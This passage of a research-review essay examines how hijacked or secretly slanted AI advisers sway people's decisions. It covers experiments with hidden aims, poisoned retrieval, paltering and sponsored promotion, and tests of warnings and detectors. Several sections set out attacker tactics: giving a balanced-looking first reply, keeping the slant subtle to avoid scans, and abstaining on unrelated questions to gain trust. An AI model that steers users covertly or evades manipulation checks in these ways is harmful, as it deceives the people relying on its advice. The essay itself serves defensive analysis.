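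The number of claims probably doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. The limit also changed message length and waiting time, and averages of 13 groups tend to fit a trend more closely than individual conversations do. Extra claims also seem to have diminishing returns. At the 2025 study's estimate of 0.3 points per claim, 25 extra claims should add 7.5 points, but the unrestricted models gained only 4.2 points over the restricted ones. Still, two large studies with different models and participants support the explanation based on claims, and the evidence for a rival explanation is weaker. Liu, Salvi and colleagues had linked Claude's success to its use of words such as "completely" and "totally", but the models that beat the debaters used such words less than their human opponents did.

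Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues could not determine why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument the person cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. All three could apply to the purchasing manager. If she objects that A is cheaper, the assistant can answer with B's stock of spare parts, response times, energy use and the names of ten satisfied customers. She might refute one claim, but she is unlikely to have time to check them all.

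### Selected facts and false ones

Using made-up information doesn't seem to make a model much more persuasive about ordinary politics. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the standard instruction to use facts. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, persuasion was also not positively related to the number of inaccurate claims, after controlling for the total number of claims.

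In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief by only 4.6 points, but its arguments against the theories worked about as well as the standard version's.

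Both findings make sense if an honest model's persuasiveness depends on how many true arguments each side has. Housing and immigration policies have plenty of true arguments on either side, so a model loses little by sticking to them. Most of the conspiracy theories were false, and in 15% of the conversations the honest model didn't argue for the theory and often argued against it. The choice between two good pump suppliers is much more like the housing policy. Even under a rule against false statements, an attacker promoting supplier B could have the assistant present all of B's real advantages and leave out A's.

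Selecting accurate claims worked to some extent even for the conspiracy theories. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, models that argued for the theory still raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. Participants found the model that promoted the theory no more biased than the one that argued against it, and they rated its arguments as stronger.

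People are just as poor at noticing false claims. In the debater experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

Costello and colleagues found that after a second conversation, in which a model rebutted the false claims, belief in the theory fell slightly below where it had started. But the researchers knew which conversations had been misleading and told the participants so. Users of a hijacked assistant would not be told this, and correcting false claims offers little help against an answer that contains only true ones.

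The developer's choices also make a large difference. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. It would probably resist less if asked to favour a pump maker, since nothing about that request looks false or harmful.

### Opinions and actions

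Changing what people think doesn't necessarily change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which models tried to get people to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, although support for the petitions' aims rose only slightly.

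The versions of the model that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best methods for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, raising them by 16.2 points. Mixing all the methods, including helping people plan when and how they would act, raised signatures by 23.7 points.

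The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the eight methods differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing, and a correlation is hard to detect in a few noisy averages that barely vary. The difference in who was affected is more convincing evidence that the two effects are distinct. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

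A petition asks people to act when they could do nothing. The purchasing manager is going to buy pumps anyway and only has to decide whose, so her choice is more like the quiz, where people had to pick one of two answers and the arguments clearly changed what they picked. The petition result may matter more when the firm could also put off the purchase.

### How long the effects last

Most of the effect fades within months. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 study kept 36% to 42% of their original change in opinion. According to a published summary of Lin and colleagues' paper, about a third of the effect on voters remained after more than a month.

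Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted the participants of the policy experiments again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 people answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, so its fast, dense arguments did not fade unusually quickly.

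The fading matters less when the person decides soon after the conversation. A model that wins over a voter in July may have lost most of its influence by November. But the manager will probably sign the order within days of asking, and the firm will then own B's pumps for years, even if she changes her mind. An attacker who controls an adviser has another advantage in slow decisions, because the person may consult it again at each stage, and later conversations could restore the lost influence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list repeated conversations as an open question.

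### Paid attention and ordinary use

All of these participants were paid to take part. In the 2025 experiments, they could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes, so the conversations weren't a chore. But they had already set the time aside. Outside a study, few people would spend nine minutes on a stranger's case for a housing policy, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues regard this reluctance as perhaps the most important limit on political persuasion by AI.

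An adviser doesn't face the same limit, since the manager opens the conversation herself and wants the answer. But she may read only one reply, in which case the closest figure is for the 200-word message in the first table, which had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. If she reads only the last line, which names a supplier, the number of facts above it can hardly matter.

### Campaigning and advising

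In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

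This seems hard to reconcile with the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, in which people who asked a chatbot for advice gave no more than people who asked nobody. That experiment's smaller size doesn't explain the difference, because an effect of 21% of the £97 prize would have been about £20, roughly seven times the standard error.

The most likely reason is that the models had different goals. Claude was instructed to raise the donation by giving concrete facts about what each gift achieves. The chatbot in the other experiment had no such goal and mostly went along with the user's plan, which gave users no reason to change it. The petition study fits this explanation, since the models' requests were mainly for signatures and the models raised donations by only 4.9% of the bonus.

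The amounts also differed, and it is easier to give away 20 pence than £20. Neither experiment varied the instructions while keeping the money the same, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to the amount of money.

If the instructions matter this much, an insider's edit to the system prompt looks more dangerous than a few flipped bits. One added sentence could make the assistant argue persistently for B, whereas a mild preference for B caused by flipped bits might disappear as soon as the manager objects.

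People usually know when a campaigner is trying to persuade them. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the paper. Quiz takers also learned to be careful. When someone stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the share of Claude's later arguments they accepted fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Claude's lead over human persuaders fell from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 by the tenth.

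A manager who asks for help with two offers has no reason to be on guard in this way. She expects the assistant to weigh both suppliers, so if it lists no problems with B, she may conclude that there are none. Each argument could therefore persuade her more than it would coming from a salesman. But an answer with 37 claims in favour of B and none for A would make the bias obvious, so the assistant can't use the method that worked best in these experiments, at least in its first reply. It could start with a short, fairly balanced recommendation of B and give the other arguments only if she objects, when a long, detailed reply would look like ordinary thoroughness.

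## Experiments with secretly slanted advisers

Several research teams have given an AI adviser a hidden aim, let people consult it, and measured what those people then believed or chose. These experiments come closer to decision-level hijacking than any other evidence on people. In nearly all of them, people moved towards the hidden aim, and few mentioned it unless asked to look for a hidden aim. The effect sizes are hard to compare because the teams used different baselines.

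### Hidden aims in everyday choices

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran the experiment that most resembles the purchasing manager's problem. They recruited 233 adults through WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and Prolific, a British platform for paid studies. Each participant discussed three invented situations with an assistant built on GPT-4o. About half the participants discussed shopping decisions (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop), and the others discussed emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend or criticism at work.

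Each situation came with a description of the person's needs and four options, one of which fit best. The other three were harmful in different ways. In the shopping tasks, one looked like a scam, one exceeded the budget, and one started at a low price but required a subscription that would exceed the budget over time. The products had no brand names, so participants could judge them only by their descriptions.

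Participants rated the four options from 1 to 10, talked for at least ten turns with one of three randomly assigned versions of the assistant, and rated the options again. The neutral version was instructed to give unbiased help. The second had a hidden aim, written as a scoring system: 100 points for leading the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and none for the best one. The third had the same aim and a list of eleven manipulation tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

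| Share of decisions | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shopping: kept or moved to the best option | 48.4% | 14.9% | 15.8% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: kept or moved to the best option | 65.8% | 36.9% | 39.8% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. In its abstract, the rates of harmful moves in shopping are 62.3% with the hidden aim and 35.8% with the neutral assistant, a gap of about 27 points rather than 33. Harmful moves include switches from one harmful option to another, so not everyone who made one gave up a good choice. The share of people who ended with the best option measures the damage more directly, and in shopping it fell from almost half to about one in seven.

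Much of that damage came from people missing out on help. In the emotional tasks, the neutral assistant raised the average rating of the best option from 7.2 to 8.3, while the assistant with a hidden aim left it almost unchanged, going from 6.9 to 6.7. Someone who looked only at the second group would have missed this loss. Similarly, a manager whose assistant favours B may keep her mild preference for A and still lose out, if an honest assistant would have shown her that A was much better.

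The effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The main tests treat each person's three decisions as if three different people had made them, which exaggerates the certainty, but a second analysis that allows for differences between people also found a strong effect. A bigger weakness is that participants lost nothing by picking the scam. They were choosing for an invented person, and the only bonus was for good conversation and finishing on time.

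Sabour and colleagues also looked for traits that made people easier to steer. They report that people with lower self-esteem made more harmful shopping decisions. But they tested 27 traits and circumstances in each of the two kinds of task, and two of those 54 tests were significant, about as many as chance would produce.

### What a conversation adds to one-sided information

Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India and Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the adviser. They used three kinds of question:

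- In public policy, participants gave their view on a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition.
- In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, £1,000 in Britain, between a steady fund and a risky one.
- In health, they chose between two invented supplements, for example a fast sleeping tablet that leaves many users groggy and a slower one that doesn't.

Participants answered a question on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about it, and answered again. A third learned from a model with a covert goal of arguing for one side. Another third had a model with the same kind of goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The rest turned over cards that also favoured one side. The table covers participants who started on the side opposite the one their model or cards favoured, and shows the share who crossed the midpoint.

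| | One-sided cards | Model with a covert goal | Model with a covert goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The cards were slanted too, so the table compares a slanted conversation with slanted reading, not with honest advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of managers would choose B after honest advice, 60% after reading B's brochure and 75% after talking to a slanted assistant. An experiment that compared the assistant with the brochure would find an effect of 15 points, although the slant had raised B's share by 25 points. The finance result is therefore striking, since the model beat the cards by at least 27 points.

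In health, the model without tactics did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on medical subjects may have made the model stick closely to the text it was given, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable in this domain. They also suggest that the health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Neither explanation implies that people are harder to mislead about their health.

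The effects on money were smaller than the effects on opinions. In the policy task, 12% of card readers gave part of their bonus to a campaign group, compared with about 15% of people who had talked to either model, and the difference could be chance. In the health task, about one in ten people in every group paid for a trial of the supplement. The gap was larger in finance, where 52% of card readers staked their bonus on their investment plan, compared with 60% to 62% of the others. People could stake it only on the plan they had already chosen, so the result shows that the conversations made them more willing to act on their plan, whichever fund it favoured.

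Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy questions, for instance, they were more willing to commit money or take a further step, but fewer of them strengthened the view they already held. The comparisons pool participants who read cards with those who talked to a model, so they show only that the three populations respond differently to the tasks, not which country is easiest to manipulate.

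### Manipulative language and actual influence

A hidden aim seems to matter more than manipulative technique. In the shopping and emotional tasks, the list of eleven tactics made almost no difference to people's choices. The model given that list mostly used the pleasant ones. It tried to make the user feel good about the harmful option in 30% of its replies about shopping and 46% of those about emotional problems, and made up evidence in only about 4% and 2%, respectively.

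Akbulut and colleagues measured the same thing on a larger scale. They had a language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, against 8.8% from the model given only a covert goal. Yet the two models changed about the same share of minds on policy. Across the three subjects and four outcomes, they differed significantly in only three of twelve comparisons. Two of those were in health, where the tactics seemed to help.

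Replies that appealed to fear or guilt were associated with less change of opinion, while replies that blamed another group or cast doubt on institutions and the news were associated with more. These associations don't establish which cues work, since a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. The cue counts are also imprecise. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

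*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing methods of detecting manipulation could predict influence. Its 1,035 American and British participants asked GPT-4o everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. Depending on the group, the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as to promote risky investments, a benevolent hidden incentive, or none. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after five to ten exchanges. Scores from four existing methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion did not track how far people's beliefs moved.

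That finding is slightly weaker than it sounds, because Shen and colleagues compared the scores with the size of each person's shift, regardless of direction. Someone who moved away from the model's position counted as much as someone who moved the same distance toward it. When they asked language models to predict the shift directly, the predictions correlated moderately with the actual shifts (0.3 to 0.5), but some models consistently overestimated the shifts and others underestimated them.

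Both studies suggest that a firm can't judge how dangerous its assistant is by scanning the answers for emotional pressure. A polite answer with a hidden preference for supplier B would pass such a scan. Testing with simulated users can also distort the results. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the shares of replies with manipulative cues more than doubled, to 64.5% and 22.3%.

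### Partisan advisers

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) had participants talk freely with a liberal, conservative or unbiased model and either form an opinion on political topics or allocate a budget. Those who had a partisan model were significantly more likely to adopt its opinions and make decisions that matched its bias, even when the bias opposed their own party.

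This is evidence against the reassuring idea, from research on officials, that people mostly follow advice when it suits what they already believe. The idea may still be partly right, because people may have moved less towards a model that opposed their views than towards one that shared them. But a slant that sways people across parties could turn some opponents of a project into supporters.

The slanted advisers swayed people who knew more about AI slightly less, and Fisher and colleagues suggest that education might therefore protect users. But the correlation was weak, and people who know about AI differ from others in many ways, so this is little evidence that training would help. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of AI training and still followed planted errors.

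### People who used a poisoned system

In the studies above, researchers put the slant in the adviser's instructions or configuration. In a few others, they attacked a retrieval system and then let people use it, so those studies cover more of the steps between an attacker's access and a user's decision.

Gong and colleagues tested DiscourseFlip, their method of planting a few pages that affect the answers to many related questions, on 81 college students in three groups. The topics were Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James. One group questioned a clean system and another questioned a poisoned one. Both groups rated each man on a seven-point scale before and after four rounds of questions. In the poisoned group, 51.85% of the students moved towards the attacker's side, and the average shift was about 23% of the scale, or roughly 1.4 points.

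With 81 students in three groups, 51.85% is 14 people out of 27, and a sample that small is compatible with a true share from about 34% to 69%. Some students in the clean group, which the paper describes only as largely stable, must also have moved in that direction by chance, so the net effect of the attack is smaller than 51.85% by an unknown amount. The topics also limit the result, since an opinion of a basketball player isn't a decision. Chen and colleagues report a similar shift, of about 20%, in a user study of FlippedRAG, which targets single questions.

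*The Illusion of Choice* (2026) reports the largest effect on decisions with a right answer. Its attack combined poisoned sources with a system prompt that told the model to reframe the evidence it retrieved. In an artificial task where the researchers knew the correct choice, the manipulation cut people's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. The accuracy of AI agents deciding on a user's behalf fell by up to 28 points.

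"Up to" refers to the worst case, so the average loss may have been much smaller. The attack also needed access to both the documents and the system prompt, which an insider or a vendor might have but supplier B would not. Because the task was artificial, participants probably had no knowledge of their own to rely on, whereas the purchasing manager could call a firm that already uses B's pumps.

The experiment also tested whether people and software agents would correct their initial decisions after seeing new evidence. The agents corrected 93% of theirs, and people corrected 40%. An organisation that discovers a hijacked assistant therefore can't assume that its staff will correct their decisions once they see the right information.

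### Drafts and summaries

An assistant can influence people without giving them any advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a GPT-3-based writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts shifted toward that side, and so did the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

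So people who use a chatbot only for drafting can still absorb its slant. If a writer is preparing a briefing and the assistant keeps suggesting sentences about the risks of the cheaper supplier, she may come to believe them, and her readers will treat them as her own judgement.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues later repeated the design on other social issues with about 2,600 people. Opinions again moved towards the suggestions, and most participants didn't notice the bias. Warning them about it beforehand or afterwards didn't reduce the shift, perhaps because a general warning gives people nothing specific to correct for.

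Summaries can have the same effect by changing the emphasis. Researchers at the University of California San Diego had 70 people read either customer reviews of products such as headsets or summaries of those reviews written by language models. People said they would buy the product 84% of the time after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original. Nobody had tampered with the models. The study was small and measured only stated intentions, but it suggests that an attacker who wanted a summary to favor B's offer would be reinforcing a slant that models sometimes introduce anyway.

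### Whether people notice

Sabour and colleagues invited open comments at the end of the experiment without asking about hidden aims, and few participants mentioned signs of influence, such as a feeling that the assistant had an ulterior motive.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

Each cell has about 40 people, so 28.9% is 11 people. Others may have had doubts and not written them down. Even so, 87% of the shoppers whose assistant had a hidden aim called it helpful, compared with 97.5% of those with the neutral one. The tactics seem to have made shoppers more suspicious without changing more of their decisions, which gives an attacker a reason not to use these tactics.

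Akbulut and colleagues asked participants more directly whether the chatbot, which had argued for one side throughout, had given "a balanced and objective perspective". On a five-point scale, people who had discussed policy or finance gave average ratings between 3.5 and 3.7, so they leaned towards agreeing. The average was about 2.5 for health, where the model changed fewer minds. People may have resisted the model there because they noticed its slant, or they may simply have rated it lower because they found it dull and repetitive.

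People asked to look for manipulation often suspect it but rarely identify its target. The third group of students in the DiscourseFlip study used the poisoned system and judged whether its answers showed signs of deliberate manipulation. When the target was Biden, 74% suspected something, but only 22% named him. When it was James, 48% suspected something and 7% named him. Gong and colleagues conclude that more than 85% of these judgements missed the attack, which is correct if a user has to identify the target. But in about 60% of the judgements, students sensed that something was wrong.

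It is unclear whether that was insight, because people told to look for manipulation tend to find some, and none of the students given those instructions used the clean system. *The Illusion of Choice* shows that false alarms can be common. After disclosure, 60% of the people who had used the manipulated system recognised the manipulation, but the false-alarm rate was 30%.

Those two rates make suspicion fairly uninformative. Suppose that one assistant in 100 is slanted, and that 60% of the users of slanted assistants and 30% of the users of honest ones become suspicious. Then only about 2% of the suspicious users really have a slanted assistant:

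$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.6}{0.01 \times 0.6 + 0.99 \times 0.3} \approx 0.02$$

A firm that investigated every complaint would spend nearly all its effort on honest assistants, but ignoring complaints would lose it the only warning that most users can give. Agents can't replace user complaints, because the agents' false alarm rate was 48%.

Suspecting the wrong bias can also do harm. A manager might sense that her assistant is biased and wrongly conclude that it favours expensive products. If she then rated B's offer lower because it was the more expensive one, she might be right by luck. But if the attacker had been promoting the cheaper supplier, the same correction would make her error worse.

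### Comparisons, stakes and samples

The experiments on shopping, partisan models and poisoned retrieval come closest to comparing a slanted adviser with an honest one. But the neutral assistant in the shopping study was instructed to work for the user's benefit, which probably made it a better adviser than a typical untampered product. A real assistant might have raised the best option's rating by less than a full point, in which case users would lose less from a hijacking than the study implies.

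None of these teams let people consult a model whose weights an attacker had changed. They used instructions, planted documents or both, and the instructions were often blunt, such as offering points for steering the user to a scam. Yan and colleagues' bit flips produce a milder slant, and nobody has measured how people respond to it. The teams also didn't report how far the slanted advice differed from the honest advice on a common scale, so we can't calculate a pass-through to compare with the 37% from the pension study.

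Low stakes could bias the results either way. A person with real money at risk might look for reviews, find none, and refuse to pre-order. But the harmful options in the shopping study had visible flaws, and people still moved towards them. A manager choosing between two good pump offers would have no such flaws to notice. Ethics rules stop researchers from causing serious losses, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, so experiments of this kind will probably never settle how people behave when a bad decision would really hurt them.

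All of these studies measured people within a single session, so they can't show whether months of use would make a manager warier of her assistant or less careful. In the emotional tasks, people became somewhat more likely to make a harmful move over the three situations, which hints that they may grow less careful, but the trend was not quite significant.

The participants were mostly paid volunteers and students, and those recruited through Prolific and similar platforms use AI more than most people do. In Shen and colleagues' sample, 72% used AI frequently or daily. Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported physical or mental illness, to protect them, so their sample leaves out some of the people a manipulative adviser could hurt most.

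None of these experiments focused on people doing their own jobs. An experienced buyer should be harder to steer than a volunteer, although the automation studies of pilots and doctors show that expertise protects people only partly. But the buyer also has less time for each question than someone who has agreed to spend an hour on the study.

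## Checks by users, organisations and regulators

Hashing the weights exposes a swapped model file, and balancing the retrieved evidence reduces the influence of planted pages, but each defends against only one kind of attack. Other checks don't depend on how the attacker got in. A manager can form her own view before she asks, a firm can get a second opinion or test its assistant regularly, and a government can set rules for the companies that build and run AI assistants. Most of these checks act when a person reads the advice and decides. Researchers have mostly tested them on advisers that were plainly wrong, so their effect on advice slanted towards one of two reasonable options is largely inferred.

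### Judging before asking

The quickest check is for a purchasing manager to write down which supplier she prefers, and why, before she consults an AI assistant. This takes a few minutes and gives her a judgement of her own to compare with the advice.

The evidence that judging a case first helps people resist wrong AI advice is weaker than it first looks. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged legal cases and received an AI assessment either before or after giving their verdict. When the assessment was wrong, verdicts given before seeing it were closer to what the testimonies indicated. But those people hadn't seen any AI advice yet, so the comparison shows that wrong advice harms judgement, not that judging first helps people resist it. The study does support keeping the first judgement on file, where a colleague can compare it with the final choice.

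Judging first also reduces the benefit of good advice, though it's unclear by how much. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with a customised GPT. They scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that was not significant, compared with 75% using conventional resources. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions hardly helped doctors who had already formed a hypothesis, and clinicians interviewed for *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* tended to stay anchored on their own unassisted diagnosis. Anchoring protects people from slanted advice but also makes them ignore correct advice, so a firm would do best to reserve judging first for large or contested decisions.

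The manager should keep her first judgement out of the chat. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people stated which way they were leaning before they consulted a model, and the model gave 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it. If she types that she prefers A, the assistant may mostly describe A's strengths. That emphasis could hide a mild slant towards B, but it would also deprive her of the criticism she consulted the assistant to get.

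### Interfaces that make people think

Designers can build the same idea into the software. A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick acceptance, for example by making people wait for a suggestion or answer a question before they continue. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the experiment that most later work starts from. The analysis covered 199 Americans, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and replace it. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right on 75% of questions.

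| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that when its advice was correct, people got about 72% right with ordinary advice and about 67% with a forcing function. The forcing functions therefore lowered accuracy by roughly five points when the advice was correct and raised it by 19 when the advice was wrong. The gap in accuracy between correct and wrong advice, which an attacker exploits, shrank from about 64 points to 40. That is a useful reduction, but on the questions with wrong advice people still did far worse than those who had no AI.

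Later results are mixed. According to *Who Does What?* (2026), some studies found that forcing functions worsened automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures against mental shortcuts, such as anchoring on the first suggestion, only as potential remedies.

The type of question seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort, and combining the two questions was no better. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a firm that chose its interface by surveying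 staff would probably choose the less effective one.

Asking about assumptions should help with a slanted comparison of suppliers. If the assistant recommends B, the manager can ask herself what the answer assumes about the cost of a stopped machine. An inflated weight on repair speed is easier to spot this way than by looking for false statements, because the weight is an assumption. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test this, and their participants judged drafts, not recommendations.

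Another approach is to have the model help with parts of the work and leave the final answer to the person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes a test on 122 questions that the model was unsure about. Showing people the model's two leading answers helped them when the model was right and gave no significant benefit when it was wrong. Splitting the task into smaller questions, which people answered without seeing the model's answer, didn't produce this imbalance. The drawback is that the person has to do more of the work.

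Giving people more information about an AI's advice doesn't seem to help them judge it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer displays of advice from an AI that was 75% accurate changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect advice. When people overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. General distrust of an assistant that is usually right would therefore cause more mistakes in a firm than it prevented.

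### Marking doubtful claims and declining to answer

A system can also direct users to check particular claims. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length, using a search tool built on GPT-3. For some participants, the tool highlighted in red any measurement the model had given a probability of 50% or less. On a question where the model tended to be wrong, 26% of people without highlighting chose the right car. The share was 53% with red highlighting alone and 58% when the tool also highlighted confident figures in green. Most of the improvement came from people who saw the red and asked again, which took them some extra time.

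The benefit of highlighting wouldn't carry over well to a hijacked model. The highlighting depends on the model's own confidence, and an attacker who has shifted the model towards B has probably made it confident about B. Participants also double-checked by asking the same tool, which gave better answers because the researchers had supplied it with the true measurements for every query after the first on that question. A hijacked assistant would give the same slanted advice again. Highlighting would be more useful if a separate program produced it by comparing the answer with the suppliers' own documents.

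Some developers want models to abstain from advising when they are likely to be wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people react to this. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, each time choosing an option before seeing any advice. In one group, the AI always advised. In the other, it replied "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions, after participants had read that it would advise only when its input was judged beneficial. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

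| Switched to the AI's recommendation | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The advice was always sound and the abstentions were random, so the change came from how people saw the adviser. Greater acceptance by the self-rated experts is a benefit when the advice is sound, but it is worrying with a hijacked model, which could decline a few unrelated questions to gain influence over confident users, who are normally the hardest to sway. Abstention protects people only if the model abstains on the slanted topic, which an attacker has reason to prevent.

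### Warnings and disclosure

Warnings that an assistant may be biased are easy to give, which partly explains why companies and legislators like them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that general warnings about a biased writing assistant didn't reduce its effect. More specific warnings have also done poorly.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The last column of the table below scores how accurately people identified the promoted books afterwards, with a zero for those who noticed no bias.

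| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

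The warning and labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, but the reduction was not statistically significant. The standard errors are compatible with anything from no benefit to a reduction of about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would leave most of the promotion's effect in place, although the label was right beside the promoted book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants who preferred their book to a dollar fell by only about 5 points.

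Hiding the persuasion reduced the chatbot's influence much more than disclosing it did. When the chatbot had to stay subtle, its lead over the neutral chatbot fell from 34 points to 14. A check that makes obvious steering risky could therefore limit an attacker even if it never catches one. Subtle steering is still dangerous, because a 14-point lead is large for a shop or a ministry.

A warning can lower people's trust in an adviser without measurably reducing its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. Banners warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust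 by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but didn't significantly reduce people's belief that they had been in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship. Warnings may work less well against flattery because people want to believe it. The manager has no such stake in supplier B, so a warning might work somewhat better on her.

Warnings that appear during the conversation look more promising. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, built a separate program that watches a chat and alerts the user to five kinds of manipulation, including favouring a brand. They tested it on 150 people who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that had scripted manipulations. People followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations without the program and 53.7% with an alert at the moment of manipulation. When the program also required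 a written response, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from having no program. Briefing people in advance didn't help significantly either.

Eighty per cent of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the successful alerts didn't lead more people to do so. So people acted more cautiously without being able to identify the manipulation. Each group had only about 30 people, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The 53.7% figure also overstates the remaining effect of manipulation, because some people would have accepted the same suggestions from an honest chatbot. A program that judges one message at a time would also struggle to detect a hijacked adviser whose answers look reasonable individually and show a slant only across hundreds of them.

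A more basic limit of disclosure is that operators can only disclose influence they know about. A shop knows which of its books are sponsored and can label them, but an operator may not know that an outsider has hijacked its assistant.

### Asking a second model or a person

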